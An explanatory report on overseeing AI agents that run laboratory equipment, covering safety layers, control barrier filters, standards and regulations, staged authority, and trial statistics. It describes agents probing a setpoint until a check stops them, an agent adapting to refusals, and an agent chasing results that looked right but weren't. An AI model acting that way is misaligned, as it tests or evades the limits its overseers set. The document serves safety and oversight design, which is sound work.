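An agent searching for the best temperature may keep raising the setpoint until something stops it. If a software check stops it, the agent learns where the limit is and nothing overheats. The Toronto agent adapted to its refusals in this way. If the cut-out is the first thing to stop the agent, the agent places a demand on a safety device each time it reaches the limit. One demand a week is 52 a year, which would lead to about one dangerous event every two years with the relay in the table.

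The laboratory can avoid this by spacing out the limits. For example, the agent's limit could be 70 °C, the controller's maximum 72 °C and the cut-out 75 °C, with boiling at about 78 °C. The laboratory should tell the agent its limit in advance so that it has no reason to search for it. If the software check and the controller together stop 999 out of every 1,000 excessive requests, the 52 demands a year fall to about 0.05, which is rare again.

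That result holds only if the layers fail for different reasons. If somebody mistakes ethanol for water and sets every limit for water, the agent's range, the controller and the cut-out will all allow the ethanol to boil. A second person should therefore check the cut-out's setting against the label on the solvent bottle.

Whenever the cut-out trips, the software should also pause the agent until a person has found the cause. The fuses in Chicago had been blowing since the school acquired its machine, but the physicist found the software error only after the deaths in Texas. Investigating the blown fuses earlier might have exposed it.

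### Classifying an agent by its effect on safety

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from two international standards organisations, sorts uses of AI into levels by how they relate to a safety function, such as the one the reactor's cut-out performs. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The last column of the table applies these levels to the reactor.

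| Level | Role of the AI | At the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make automated decisions | A model decides when to disconnect the heater |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automated decisions | A model looks for signs that the cut-out's sensor is failing |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, which can (B1) or can't (B2) make automated decisions as a result | An agent helps write the cut-out's program |
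| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An agent sets the temperature |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | An agent analyses data from finished experiments |

The report's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. An agent that controls the heater therefore belongs in level C, even if it has no connection to the cut-out.

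An advisory agent is harder to classify. It can't operate the equipment itself, which suggests level D. But if it recommends higher temperatures and the chemist usually agrees, the cut-out may have to act more often. Level C seems the more cautious choice for an agent that advises on a running reactor, and level D for one whose advice can't affect how often the safety equipment has to act.

TR 5469 also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards, while Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, according to the report, no known method reduces the risk enough at levels A to C. Deep learning models will probably fall into Class II or III, according to the report, and a general-purpose language model probably belongs in Class III. At level D, existing standards are enough for any class. A laboratory therefore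 has more to gain from separating the agent from the safety system than from trying to prove that the model is safe.

The report ranks inherently safe design above protective devices, and protective devices above information for users. For the reactor, the smaller heater is therefore the first choice, the cut-out the second and a warning sign the last. An instruction in the agent's prompt is most like the sign. Human supervision also has limits. In the report's example, a driver takes over from a cautious self-driving car without realising there is ice on the road.

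The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series of technical specifications is due to succeed the report. Part 1 will set requirements, including some for using conventional safety functions to protect a system that contains AI, according to the project notice for *Artificial intelligence* from DIN, the German standards body. The comment period on a draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

### A boundary written as a formula

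*Safe-SDL*, published in February 2026, starts from the problem that an AI system can write a valid command with dangerous physical effects. It proposes that laboratories define the conditions in which a system may operate, such as temperatures, pressures and compatible chemicals, and express the boundary as a function h. The system is safe while h is zero or more. For a reactor with a limit of 75 °C and a temperature T:

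h = 75 − T

h is 15 at 60 °C and −1 at 76 °C. If there are several dangers, the laboratory writes a function for each, and every function must stay at zero or above.

A fixed limit may act too late, because a vessel that is heating quickly can overshoot. *Safe-SDL* therefore uses a control barrier function, which also restricts how fast the system may approach the boundary. In its simplest form, the rule is:

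rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

Here γ (gamma) is a positive number that the laboratory chooses. For the reactor, the rule limits the rate of temperature rise to γ × (75 − T). If γ is 0.1 per minute, the reactor may warm by at most 1.5 °C a minute at 60 °C, by at most 0.5 °C a minute at 70 °C, and not at all at 75 °C.

A filter between the agent and the heater then applies the permitted power closest to what the agent requested. Suppose the reactor is at 70 °C and loses 20 watts to the room, and that warming it by 1 °C a minute takes another 30 watts. At the permitted rate of 0.5 °C a minute, the heater can use up to 20 + 15 = 35 watts. The filter would reduce a request for 50 watts to 35 and leave a request for 30 unchanged. The agent can then continue the experiment, whereas a cut-out would have ended it.

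The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the reactor and enough control over it. If the reaction gives off 30 watts at 75 °C and the vessel loses only 20, the temperature will keep rising even with the heater off, and the filter can't stop it unless the reactor has cooling. A sensor that has slipped out of the liquid would also give the filter a wrong temperature. *Safe-SDL* places the filter on dedicated hardware, separate from the planning software, but the reactor would still need its independent cut-out.

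*Safe-SDL* also proposes a sequence called CRUTD for each physical operation. The software creates a request, reserves the equipment and reads its state, simulates the operation, tests the result against the limits, and only then carries it out and confirms the outcome. In one example, an AI planner issues a command to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a rise to 300 °C, so the software rejects the command, and the planner proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. This check would work only if the simulation included the right reaction.

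There is little evidence for the complete framework. *Safe-SDL* cites models' poor results on LabSafety Bench, which support the need for outside protection but don't show that this design provides it. It also cites other groups' systems, including UniLabOS and Osprey, that use some of the same ideas. It presents the catalyst example as a real intervention, but leaves empirical results from deployment to future versions. A useful trial would be to fill a reactor with water, send the filter thousands of excessive requests, and count how often the cut-out still had to act.

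## What laws and official guidance require

Many employers have a legal duty to fit something like the cut-out on the heated reactor. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union has a law written specifically for AI agents that operate laboratory equipment. The rules that restrict such agents are mostly older ones about workers, machines and medicines, and they apply whether a person, a script or an agent sends the command. The official guidance that deals most directly with AI in control systems is not legally binding.

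### Advice from nine security agencies

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven other agencies from the United States and allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means programmable systems that interact with the physical world, such as the controls of a dam. The guidance is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, and it is voluntary even for them. A university laboratory can also choose to follow it, and much of it fits because a laboratory reactor's temperature controller works much like one in a factory.

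CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, both for safety and because AI systems can introduce delays. Adding a person makes the delay longer, so it makes sense to leave control to conventional electronics where milliseconds matter. The agencies are less worried about systems that only make recommendations, whose recommendations can go through an operator's normal procedure for approving changes. Where AI does change the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or a separate sensor to bring in a person. A laboratory with pre-approved limits could do this by pausing the agent and alerting the chemist whenever a reactor's two temperature sensors disagree.

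The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they consider the models too unreliable and too prone to inventing plausible answers. Under this advice, an agent could propose a temperature for the reactor but should not decide when to disconnect the heater. Models may become more reliable, but a simple cut-out will probably remain cheaper and easier to test.

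The agencies prefer systems that push readings out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access to it, as the collector and data diode do in an advisory-only design. They also want operators to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and to decide beforehand how poor the AI's performance must be before they switch. Manual control works only if somebody still knows how to run the reactor by hand, and the agencies warn that staff can lose such skills. To maintain them, a laboratory might run one experiment a month without the agent.

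The agencies recommend that logs identify the AI separately from ordinary users, which takes almost no effort. If an agent works through a student's account, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the student or the agent raised the temperature.

### Medicines and the draft Annex 22

A medicines quality-control laboratory tests samples from each batch before the manufacturer can release it. Its work falls under good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines consistently and to the right quality. According to IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor, EU legislation sets the binding duties and EudraLex Volume 4 provides guidance on interpreting them. Inspectors work from that guidance, so a manufacturer is much less free to ignore it than a university is to ignore the security agencies' guidance.

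Annex 22 would add guidance on AI to EudraLex Volume 4. The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* invited comments on a draft between July and October 2025. The draft covers models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input. It would keep generative AI, including language models, out of critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows language models for other uses, but qualified staff must make sure the output is suitable.

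Under the draft, a manufacturer that tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision should keep records of the reviews and monitor the reviewer's training and performance, as it would for any other manual task. The reviewer may have to check every output. This is sensible, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved.

These rules are not yet final. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reports about 1,300 comments on the draft. According to GMP Publishing, many respondents opposed a ban on particular technologies and wanted rules based on risk and intended use. EMA held a workshop with outside experts on 30 June and then reviewed their contributions in a closed session. Minutes from June give early 2027 as the planned publication date, and Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) still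 called the text a draft on 17 November.

Drapeau (2026) argues in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the proposed ban may not survive, but that language models would still struggle to meet the draft's other requirements. For example, a manufacturer has to prove that its test data are independent of the training data, which it can hardly do for a commercial model whose training data it has never seen.

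Until Annex 22 is final, the main guidance is Annex 11 on computerised systems, which, according to European Pharmaceutical Review, was last substantively updated in 2011 and was not written with machine learning in mind. Annex 11 still sets a useful test, which is that when a computer takes over a manual operation, product quality must not fall and overall risk must not rise. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s binding GMP regulations require controls to ensure that only authorised staff change production and control records.

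These rules would affect an agent like the one in Toronto, which chose which chromatography measurements to repeat. Repeating a doubtful measurement is good practice in research, but in quality control it could hide a bad batch. Suppose a faulty batch has a 10 percent chance of passing each test (an invented figure). If an agent repeats the test up to five times and stops at the first pass, the batch passes with a probability of:

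1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41, or 41 percent

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) requires a laboratory to investigate a result outside the specification instead of repeating the test until it gets a passing result. A quality-control laboratory could let an agent suggest causes of an instrument fault, but people should decide whether to retest and which results count.

### When laboratory equipment counts as machinery

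The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive. Its main provisions apply from 20 January 2027, according to Murphy (2026) in *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. The regulation defines machinery, roughly, as a powered assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves. This definition covers a robot arm but not a hotplate, though a reactor's motor-driven stirrer may bring the whole reactor within the rules.

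Both the regulation and the European Union's 2006 directive exempt machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". According to the European Commission's guide to the directive, the equipment has to go out of use when its research project ends, and permanent general-purpose equipment doesn't qualify. A rig built for one doctoral project is therefore probably exempt, while a commercial liquid handler or a permanent self-driving laboratory probably isn't. A robot that tests medicines isn't exempt either, because routine testing isn't research.

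Under the regulation, anyone who builds machinery and puts it into service for their own use counts as its manufacturer, so a laboratory can become a manufacturer without selling anything. Several machines count as one if somebody arranges and controls them to work as a whole. A European university that connected a liquid handler, a plate reader and a robotic arm, as Carnegie Mellon did, might therefore have built a new machine. The university would then have to assess the risks, prepare technical documents and apply the CE marking, which declares that the machine meets EU requirements. Using a common driver such as MHS does not shorten this process.

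Connecting an agent to a machine the laboratory has bought raises a similar problem, because the laboratory takes on a manufacturer's duties for the change if it is a "substantial modification". A change made by physical or digital means is a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates or increases a danger, and it requires certain new protective measures. Connecting an agent that moves a robot arm only within the arm's existing speed limits and behind its existing screen is unlikely to qualify. The change probably does qualify if the agent needs the arm to reach beyond the screen and the laboratory has to add a light barrier and alter the safety controls to make this safe.

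The regulation also requires manufacturers to ensure that connecting another device, including a remote one, does not lead to a hazardous situation. An agent usually reaches a machine through such a connection. In CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), industry groups asked for more time to meet the cybersecurity provisions, but the EU's July 2026 amendments to the regulation did not grant it.

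### When an agent counts as a safety component

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest product requirements on "high-risk" systems. If EU product law requires an outside body to assess a product, AI is high-risk when it is that product or a safety component of it. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed what counts as a safety component.

A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A model that decides when to disconnect the reactor's heater clearly has one. An agent that only looks for a better yield does not, because the amended act excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or performance optimisation. But AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies, whatever its stated purpose. The law firm Paul, Weiss therefore advises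 providers to consider guardrails against realistic failures.

The reactor's cut-out could therefore affect the agent's legal status. If the agent is the only thing keeping the ethanol below its boiling point, a mistake could burn someone, and describing the agent as an optimiser would not help. With an independent cut-out, the agent's failure alone should endanger nobody, so the laboratory has a much better argument that the agent is not a safety component. (It would still be at level C in ISO/IEC TR 5469.)

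Most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements for machinery will come through the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes amendments that require the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, concludes that in principle manufacturers will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. A laboratory buying a robot in December 2026 can't yet expect it to meet these requirements.

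The AI Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent that a physics group builds only to run its own ion trap probably qualifies, even if it uses a commercial model. A general assistant sold to the public is not exempt just because a chemist uses it for research. A medicines quality laboratory can't rely on the exemption for batch testing.

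Organisations that are not exempt must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though since July 2026 the act has made clear that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. Training for someone supervising the reactor would usefully cover what the agent can't measure, such as the solvent.

### What US employers owe their staff

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires US employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To enforce this "general duty", the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must show, among other things, that a feasible way to reduce the hazard existed. Hot, flammable solvent is a recognised hazard and a cut-out is a feasible remedy, even though an AI agent may be new. An employer could not easily defend a missing cut-out by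 arguing that nobody expected the agent to overheat the vessel.

OSHA's laboratory standard (29 CFR 1910.1450) adds more specific duties for laboratories that use hazardous chemicals. The employer must write and carry out a chemical hygiene plan, which must specify the operations that need prior approval from the employer or someone the employer designates. The plan is a good place to record the classes of command an agent may send. If it requires a named person's approval to heat ethanol above 70 °C, the laboratory must get that approval even when the request comes from software overnight.

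Maintenance falls under another rule, lockout/tagout (29 CFR 1910.147). Before someone services a machine that could start unexpectedly and injure them, they must isolate it from its energy sources, for example by locking a breaker in the off position. Push buttons and other control-circuit devices do not count as isolation, so pausing the agent or removing its write access isn't enough to protect a technician reaching into a robot's enclosure. If the equipment has a plug, the technician can unplug it and keep the plug under their control.

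OSHA's rules don't protect everyone in a laboratory. OSHA does not directly cover state and local government employers, so workers at a public university are covered only if their state has its own OSHA-approved plan. Students who are not employees generally fall outside the Occupational Safety and Health Act. In the EU, national laws implement a 1989 workplace safety directive that requires employers to assess risks and protect workers in every aspect of their work. Those laws still apply to research equipment that is exempt from the Machinery Regulation.

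### Who answers for an agent's command

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't owe a duty or pay for damage. CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners hold people responsible for functional safety. Under US workplace law, the duty belongs mainly to the employer, whichever design the laboratory has chosen, and does not pass to a chemist who clicks "Approve".

Individuals can still face criminal charges over laboratory accidents. After a research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, died of burns from a December 2008 laboratory fire, prosecutors charged both the university's governing board and the professor who ran the laboratory. Both cases ended in agreements without convictions. No AI was involved, but a supervisor who let an agent run a dangerous reaction without proper protection could face similar legal scrutiny.

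Suppliers may share the liability if their product was defective. A new EU product liability directive expressly covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows compensation for injuries but not for damage to property used only for professional purposes. A technician burned because of a defective agent could therefore claim under the directive, but a laboratory whose €40,000 detector the agent destroyed would have to rely on its contract or other national law. In the United States, an injured employee usually receives workers' compensation instead of suing the employer, but may be able to sue the supplier.

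Responsibility is harder to trace when several people have shaped the command. Suppose a student tells an agent that the vessel's maximum is 120 °C, the MHS driver uses that figure, a colleague approves a campaign, and the ethanol boils. The employer remains responsible for its workers' safety. But unless the laboratory has named someone who must check the limit, everyone can reasonably say they thought somebody else had checked it. This is why the agencies recommend defining these roles in advance.

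### The rules in three laboratories

Accelerators have additional rules because they produce radiation. The US Department of Energy's worker safety rule (10 CFR Part 851) applies to contractors at its laboratories, such as the one that houses the Advanced Light Source. The department's 2022 order on accelerator safety requires an approved "safety envelope", a set of conditions within which the machine must operate. The order binds a laboratory through its contract, so the laboratory should check which version the contract includes. An agent may adjust magnets inside the envelope, but neither the agent nor an operator may go beyond it. In the EU, accelerators generally need registration or a licence under national radiation law. DGUV, the German association of statutory accident insurers, acknowledges in its guidance for large research centres that existing equipment and workplace law does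 not fully suit research. People who build unusual machines therefore have to work out and justify more of the protection themselves.

| Laboratory | Binding in the United States | Binding in the EU | Voluntary or not yet in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| University chemistry laboratory | General duty, laboratory standard and lockout, where OSHA or a state plan covers the employer | National workplace law; machinery rules, unless the equipment is for temporary research; AI training duty, unless the agent is solely for research | Security agencies' guidance; AI requirements for machinery, due by August 2028 |
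| Medicines quality laboratory | Workplace law; FDA manufacturing regulations | National workplace law; GMP legislation, interpreted through Annex 11; machinery rules; AI training duty | Annex 22, planned for early 2027; security agencies' guidance |
| Accelerator | Energy Department safety rule and accelerator order at its laboratories; workplace and state radiation law elsewhere | National workplace and radiation law; machinery rules for equipment that is not exempt | Security agencies' guidance; AI requirements for machinery, due by August 2028 |

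## When to give an agent more authority, and when to withdraw it

A laboratory that complies with every rule on machinery and workplace safety still has to decide whether its agent may heat a reactor without asking. Refusing has drawbacks even though it looks cautious, and they are easy to overlook because an experiment that nobody ran leaves no record.

### What caution costs

If an instrument runs only when a chemist is there to answer requests, eight hours a day and five days a week, it sits idle for 128 of the week's 168 hours. Getting more use from it means coming in at night. Zihao Song, the Washington doctoral student whose agent monitors DNA reactions, described changing plates at 4 a.m., according to elmerdata.ai. Song also estimated that designing a protein on a computer can cost about one cent, while testing it at the bench costs roughly $100 and takes a week of labour. At those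 prices, most designs are never tested. Riddle (2026) reports in *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* that scientists who build these laboratories say they want robots to take over their most laborious tasks.

An agent can also respond faster than a person. If a fault overheated the ethanol, an agent with permission to turn the heater down could do so long before a chemist reached it. The reactor's cut-out would also stop the ethanol from boiling, but it would end the experiment, whereas the agent might save the batch.

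Fewer people near dangerous equipment means fewer injuries. Much of this benefit comes from remote control, which doesn't require an agent, but a human operator has to be awake. The headline of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests that people still do some of this work at night. When a robot jams and nobody can fix it remotely, someone has to reach into the machine.

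Machines also make fewer mistakes in repetitive work. If a person makes one pipetting error in 500 transfers (an invented rate), a 384-well plate has a 54 percent chance of containing at least one error. At one error in 10,000, the chance is about 4 percent. Le Cong, the Stanford researcher who co-founded LabOS, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that AI could make experiments easier to reproduce, citing a 2016 survey in which about 70 percent of 1,500 scientists could not replicate other people's experiments and half could not replicate their own. Exact repetition would help with part of that problem, but it would not correct a badly designed experiment.

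elmerdata.ai argues that a laboratory should compare an agent with its present way of working, including the delays and mistakes, and not with an imaginary person who never errs. That is the right comparison, but few laboratories have measured how often their own people make mistakes.

### Choosing the destination

Cong thinks people should set the objectives and constraints, interpret the results and take responsibility for the risks, but don't always need to carry out the work themselves when AI can do it. Cong still calls the fully self-driving laboratory a bad idea. The comparison is with self-driving cars, where people choose the destination but don't drive. GEN cites figures it attributes to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, according to which these cars crash 68 percent less often per mile than human drivers in the same environment.

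Calculating a figure like the 68 percent requires counts of crashes and miles driven for both self-driving cars and human drivers. Laboratories seem to have no comparable record. Injury reports go to employers, insurers or regulators, many near misses go unreported, and hardly anyone counts the hours worked. So nobody can say whether an agent would operate a heater more safely than a chemist, or by how much.

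Gathering the evidence would take a while. Suppose people have one serious mishap in every 20,000 hours of operating a reactor, again an invented rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent does better, a laboratory would need about 60,000 hours without a serious mishap. That is nearly seven years of continuous operation on one reactor, or about four months on 20. Car companies can collect such data quickly because they have large fleets, but laboratories would have to pool their data. Minor errors such as failed transfers are frequent enough for one laboratory to compare people and agents within weeks.

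The comparison with cars has other weaknesses. Unlike a crash, a contaminated sample can go unnoticed for months. Researchers also often run experiments because nobody has done them before, so an agent's good record on old experiments may not apply to the next one. Cong's argument is strongest for routine work, where the equipment, materials and correct result stay the same.

Cong would also tell the agent, "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." This is a good rule, but software that rejects unlisted commands enforces it better than a prompt does.

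### The case for keeping people involved

Helleckes, Putz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation* for lasting human oversight in bioprocessing, which uses living cells to make products such as medicines. They expect hybrid laboratories, in which a few heavily used processes run almost by themselves and people do the rest by hand or with some automation. Over the next three to five years, they would leave routine decisions and troubleshooting to agents and keep people at the centre of anomaly detection, planning and safety-critical judgement, a balance they consider necessary.

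Some of their reasons are economic, since automating a step that a laboratory needs twice a year rarely pays for itself. Others concern scale. A culture that grows well in 250 millilitres may behave quite differently in a tank of many thousands of litres, where mixing is harder and mistakes are far more expensive. They also warn that an unattended laboratory could make a virus more dangerous or produce a controlled drug, which they consider unlikely but important to prevent.

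They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how often AI tools for designing and checking protocols fail in production, or how much oversight they need. That uncertainty supports caution now, but better measurements could weaken the case for it. The danger of misuse is more lasting, because a more reliable agent would also make a harmful product more reliably. Their preference for having humans detect anomalies seems too broad. The Boston College agents missed a jammed motor and a bent tip, but an agent at QuEra, the quantum computer company, found a source of laser noise that a specialist had overlooked.

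*Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* ties autonomy to verification. In its staged roadmap, scientists set the goals and limits, agents help plan and coordinate the work, and instruments return evidence that software can check. People then interpret the results and keep control of high-consequence decisions. Reliable evidence matters when a laboratory decides whether to give an agent more authority based on its record. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 transfers, 30 of them deliver the wrong volume, and the equipment detects only two of those errors. The logged success rate would be 99.8 percent, but the true rate would be 97 percent. The laboratory would need a better sensor before extending the trial.

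Cong and both papers call for people to set the goals, so their positions differ less than their language suggests. They still differ on how much of the execution people should supervise, which a laboratory can decide separately for each action.

### Promoting one action at a time

For example, the laboratory eventually wants the agent to choose the reactor's temperature setpoints between 20 and 70 °C, within pre-approved limits. The agent can gain this authority in four stages, while its authority over other commands stays the same.

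| Stage | What happens when the agent asks for 65 °C | What the laboratory can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The request goes to a simulated reactor, or to a real one filled with water | How the agent handles faults such as a loose sensor |
| Recorded advice | The request goes into a log, and the operator decides without seeing it | How the agent's choices compare with the operator's |
| Approval | The request runs if a person releases it | How the agent responds to the results of its own actions |
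| Limits | The request runs if software finds it within range | Whether the agent does as well with nobody watching |

The first stage should expose the agent to many problems. In *Multi-Agent AI Could Coordinate Future Autonomous Materials Labs*, Gaulin summarises a proposal by A. Gilad Kusne and Austin McDannald of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to test agents in digital or physical "sandboxes" before letting them control hazardous or expensive equipment. In these sandboxes, managers could stage instrument failures and feed in unusual data. Kusne and McDannald consider language models risky for direct control, and suggest using them for communication while more interpretable, physics-informed AI runs the instruments. They also note that settings that are safe separately can be hazardous together, so the tests should cover combinations.

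During the second stage, the operator should decide before seeing the agent's advice. Otherwise automation bias will make the operator agree with the agent more often, and the laboratory will count that deference as evidence that the agent's advice is good.

At the third stage, the laboratory should judge the agent by its results rather than by how often people click "Approve", since reviewers miss errors. At the fourth, the agent might begin with a range of 55 to 65 °C while someone is in the room. The laboratory could then widen the range, and only later allow night work. The Boston College microscope agent gained authority in a similar way, and the ALICE-FIT plan requires a read-only pilot before the agent controls anything. Liu and colleagues let their Toronto agent work overnight within approved limits.

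If a laboratory has withheld a command from an agent because the command could injure someone, it should not grant that command on the basis of the agent's record, however good. Even 10,000 perfect recommendations about when to open the hydrogen valve would not justify letting the agent open it.

### What disagreement proves

Suppose the laboratory records 300 decisions about the heater, and the agent agrees with the operator in 270 of them, or 90 percent. If the operator left the temperature alone in 270 cases, an agent that always recommended no change would have had the same agreement rate. The laboratory should therefore look separately at the 30 decisions where the operator changed the temperature.

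When an operator and the agent disagree, the operator may be the one who is wrong, perhaps because of tiredness or a habit of running reactions cool. The outcome doesn't always show who was right. If the agent recommended 65 °C, the operator kept the reactor at 60 °C and the yield was poor, nobody knows what 65 °C would have produced. When the question matters, the laboratory can run the reaction both ways on a small scale. Otherwise, an expert can grade both choices without knowing which was the agent's.

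In some disagreements, the operator knew something the agent didn't, such as the name on the solvent bottle. A barcode reader might fix this, but a more capable model would still lack the information. Some disagreements also matter far more than others. A single recommendation to heat diethyl ether to 60 °C should delay giving the agent more authority, even if it was right in the other 29 disagreements.

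Agreement can also mislead, because the agent and the operator can make the same mistake. This is quite likely if the operator trained the agent. The expert should therefore also check a random sample of the cases in which the agent and the operator agreed.

Recorded advice can't show how an agent would handle the results of its own errors. If Genentech had only recorded Claude's advice about the foaming protein, an operator would probably have moved to a clean well after the first bubble and asked about that well next. The log would have contained one bad recommendation instead of a series of retries that made more foam. This is the main reason for a stage in which the agent acts under approval, with cheap samples at first.

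### A laser controller that an agent wrote

A laboratory can also use an agent to write a program, test the program, and then let it run without the agent. QuEra did this for a laser that controls the atoms in its quantum computers. The laser has to stay at an exact frequency, but a vibration or a blocked beam can knock it off. Sometimes it then settles at a wrong frequency nearby, where it is stable and appears to have recovered. To fix this, an expert sweeps a coarse adjustment far enough to free the laser, eases back to catch the right frequency, and checks the result against an absolute reference. That takes 5 to 10 minutes, plus the drive to the laboratory if the problem occurs at night.

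QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how the company automated fault recovery. A team of specialists had spent two to three weeks writing a recovery script, but it could handle only the faults they had thought of. According to noze, the script succeeded 58 percent of the time and took about 150 seconds. QuEra then put Claude in control of about $700,000 of equipment on a dedicated test set-up, within limits that people set.

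noze reports that four separate instances of Claude took turns. One suggested an improvement, another wrote it into the script, a third ran the script on the laser, and the last one read the log and decided what to change. They repeated this hundreds of times overnight. By morning the script succeeded in 96 percent of development trials and took about six seconds. It had also changed from a fixed sequence to a set of branches that depend on the instrument readings. If the frequency has barely moved, the new script adjusts one or two controls and leaves the others alone.

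QuEra tested the finished script on seven kinds of disturbance, 100 times each, without giving it the type of disturbance. The script recovered the laser in 695 of 700 trials, or 99.3 percent, taking between 0.9 and about 14 seconds. In the other five, it correctly reported failure, and the laser was back on target before the next trial. QuEra attributes all five failures to one condition of the test set-up rather than to the script's logic.

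The rise from 58 to 99.3 percent is large, but its exact size is uncertain because the old script may not have been run through the same 700 trials. As of August 2026, QuEra had validated the new script only on the test set-up and planned to move it to live machines next.

No AI model makes decisions while the script runs, so the program that QuEra tested 700 times is the same one that will run next month. An agent, by contrast, might behave differently because of a note in its memory, a longer conversation or an update from the model's supplier. Engineers can also read the script to find every command it can send, and a misleading logbook entry cannot change what it does.

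A frozen program can handle only the situations its branches cover, and any bug in it will cause the same failure every time the same conditions arise. When it can't recover the laser, a person has to take over, perhaps with advice from an agent. If the agent then writes a better version, that version needs its own tests. QuEra can run these quickly, since even at 14 seconds each, 700 recoveries take less than three hours, not counting the time needed to create the faults.

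Claude had control of the laser while it developed the script, so freezing the program doesn't remove the risk of letting an agent experiment, but confines it to equipment set aside for testing, with people watching. QuEra (2026) says that engineers reviewed every step and decided what counted as proof. The laser specialist Evgeny Ostroumov stopped the agent more than once from pursuing results that looked right but weren't. According to noze, Claude also could not diagnose faults in the physical hardware.

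In QuEra's second project, the agent is still in control during operation. It adjusted 12 linked laser settings, trying about 12,500 combinations without causing a frequency jump, and cut the laser's noise fivefold. It suppressed noise that the specialist's manual tuning had left behind, at a frequency people don't normally monitor. As elmerdata.ai points out, evidence about autonomy in development does not transfer to autonomy in operation. The script's 99.3 percent therefore can't justify leaving the tuning agent unattended. That would require a record of the tuning agent's own performance.

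### How many successes are enough

QuEra's five failures in 700 trials give an observed rate of 0.7 percent, but the true rate could be higher. If it were 1.5 percent, 700 trials would produce 10.5 failures on average, and five or fewer only about one time in 20. The 95 percent one-sided upper bound is therefore about 1.5 percent, roughly twice the observed rate.

When there are no failures at all, the calculation is simpler. If a program fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95 percent confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, that chance has to fall to 0.05:

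(1 − 0.0001)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

As a rule of thumb, the number of flawless trials needed is three divided by the failure rate one wants to rule out. A single failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Time for the flawless trials at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
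| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 5 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 4 years |

QuEra's other results look less conclusive by the same method. Each kind of disturbance had only 100 trials, so even a perfect record would leave a possible failure rate of 3 percent. The laser also jumped by itself 43 times during the pilot and recovered automatically each time. These recoveries are valuable evidence because nobody chose the faults, but 43 successes can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 7 percent. QuEra credits the recoveries to the agent in its announcement, but it is unclear how many of them involved the finished script. After the agent tuned the laser, it ran for about 19 hours without losing its frequency. It had previously lost it 1.6 times an hour, a rate that would have produced about 30 losses in that time. The improvement is real, but the run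 rules out only a rate above about one loss every six hours.

All of these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble later use. QuEra's five failures had a common cause, so they may have been closer to one event than to five. If that cause never arises on a customer's machine, the script may do better than 99.3 percent, but if it is common there, the script may do much worse. The success rate also depends on the mix of faults. QuEra tested each kind equally often, but in a busy building most faults may come from vibration.

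The number of trials a laboratory needs depends on how much damage a failure could do. A failure rate of 1.5 percent is tolerable if a failure only means resetting a laser, but far too high if it could destroy a detector. A tested interlock can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If the interlock fails once in every 100 times it is needed, 3,000 flawless trials with it support the same claim as 300,000 without it, provided that the agent and the interlock don't fail for the same reason.

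### When to take authority back

A record of success applies to a particular model operating particular equipment on a particular kind of sample. If any of these changes, the agent should go back to only advising on the affected actions until the laboratory has checked that the old evidence still applies.

| Change | Why the old record may not apply | What to do before restoring authority |
|---|---|---|
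| New model version | It may make different mistakes, even if it makes fewer | Rerun the simulations and recorded decisions |
| New prompt, tool or memory | The same model may choose differently | Rerun the simulations and recorded decisions |
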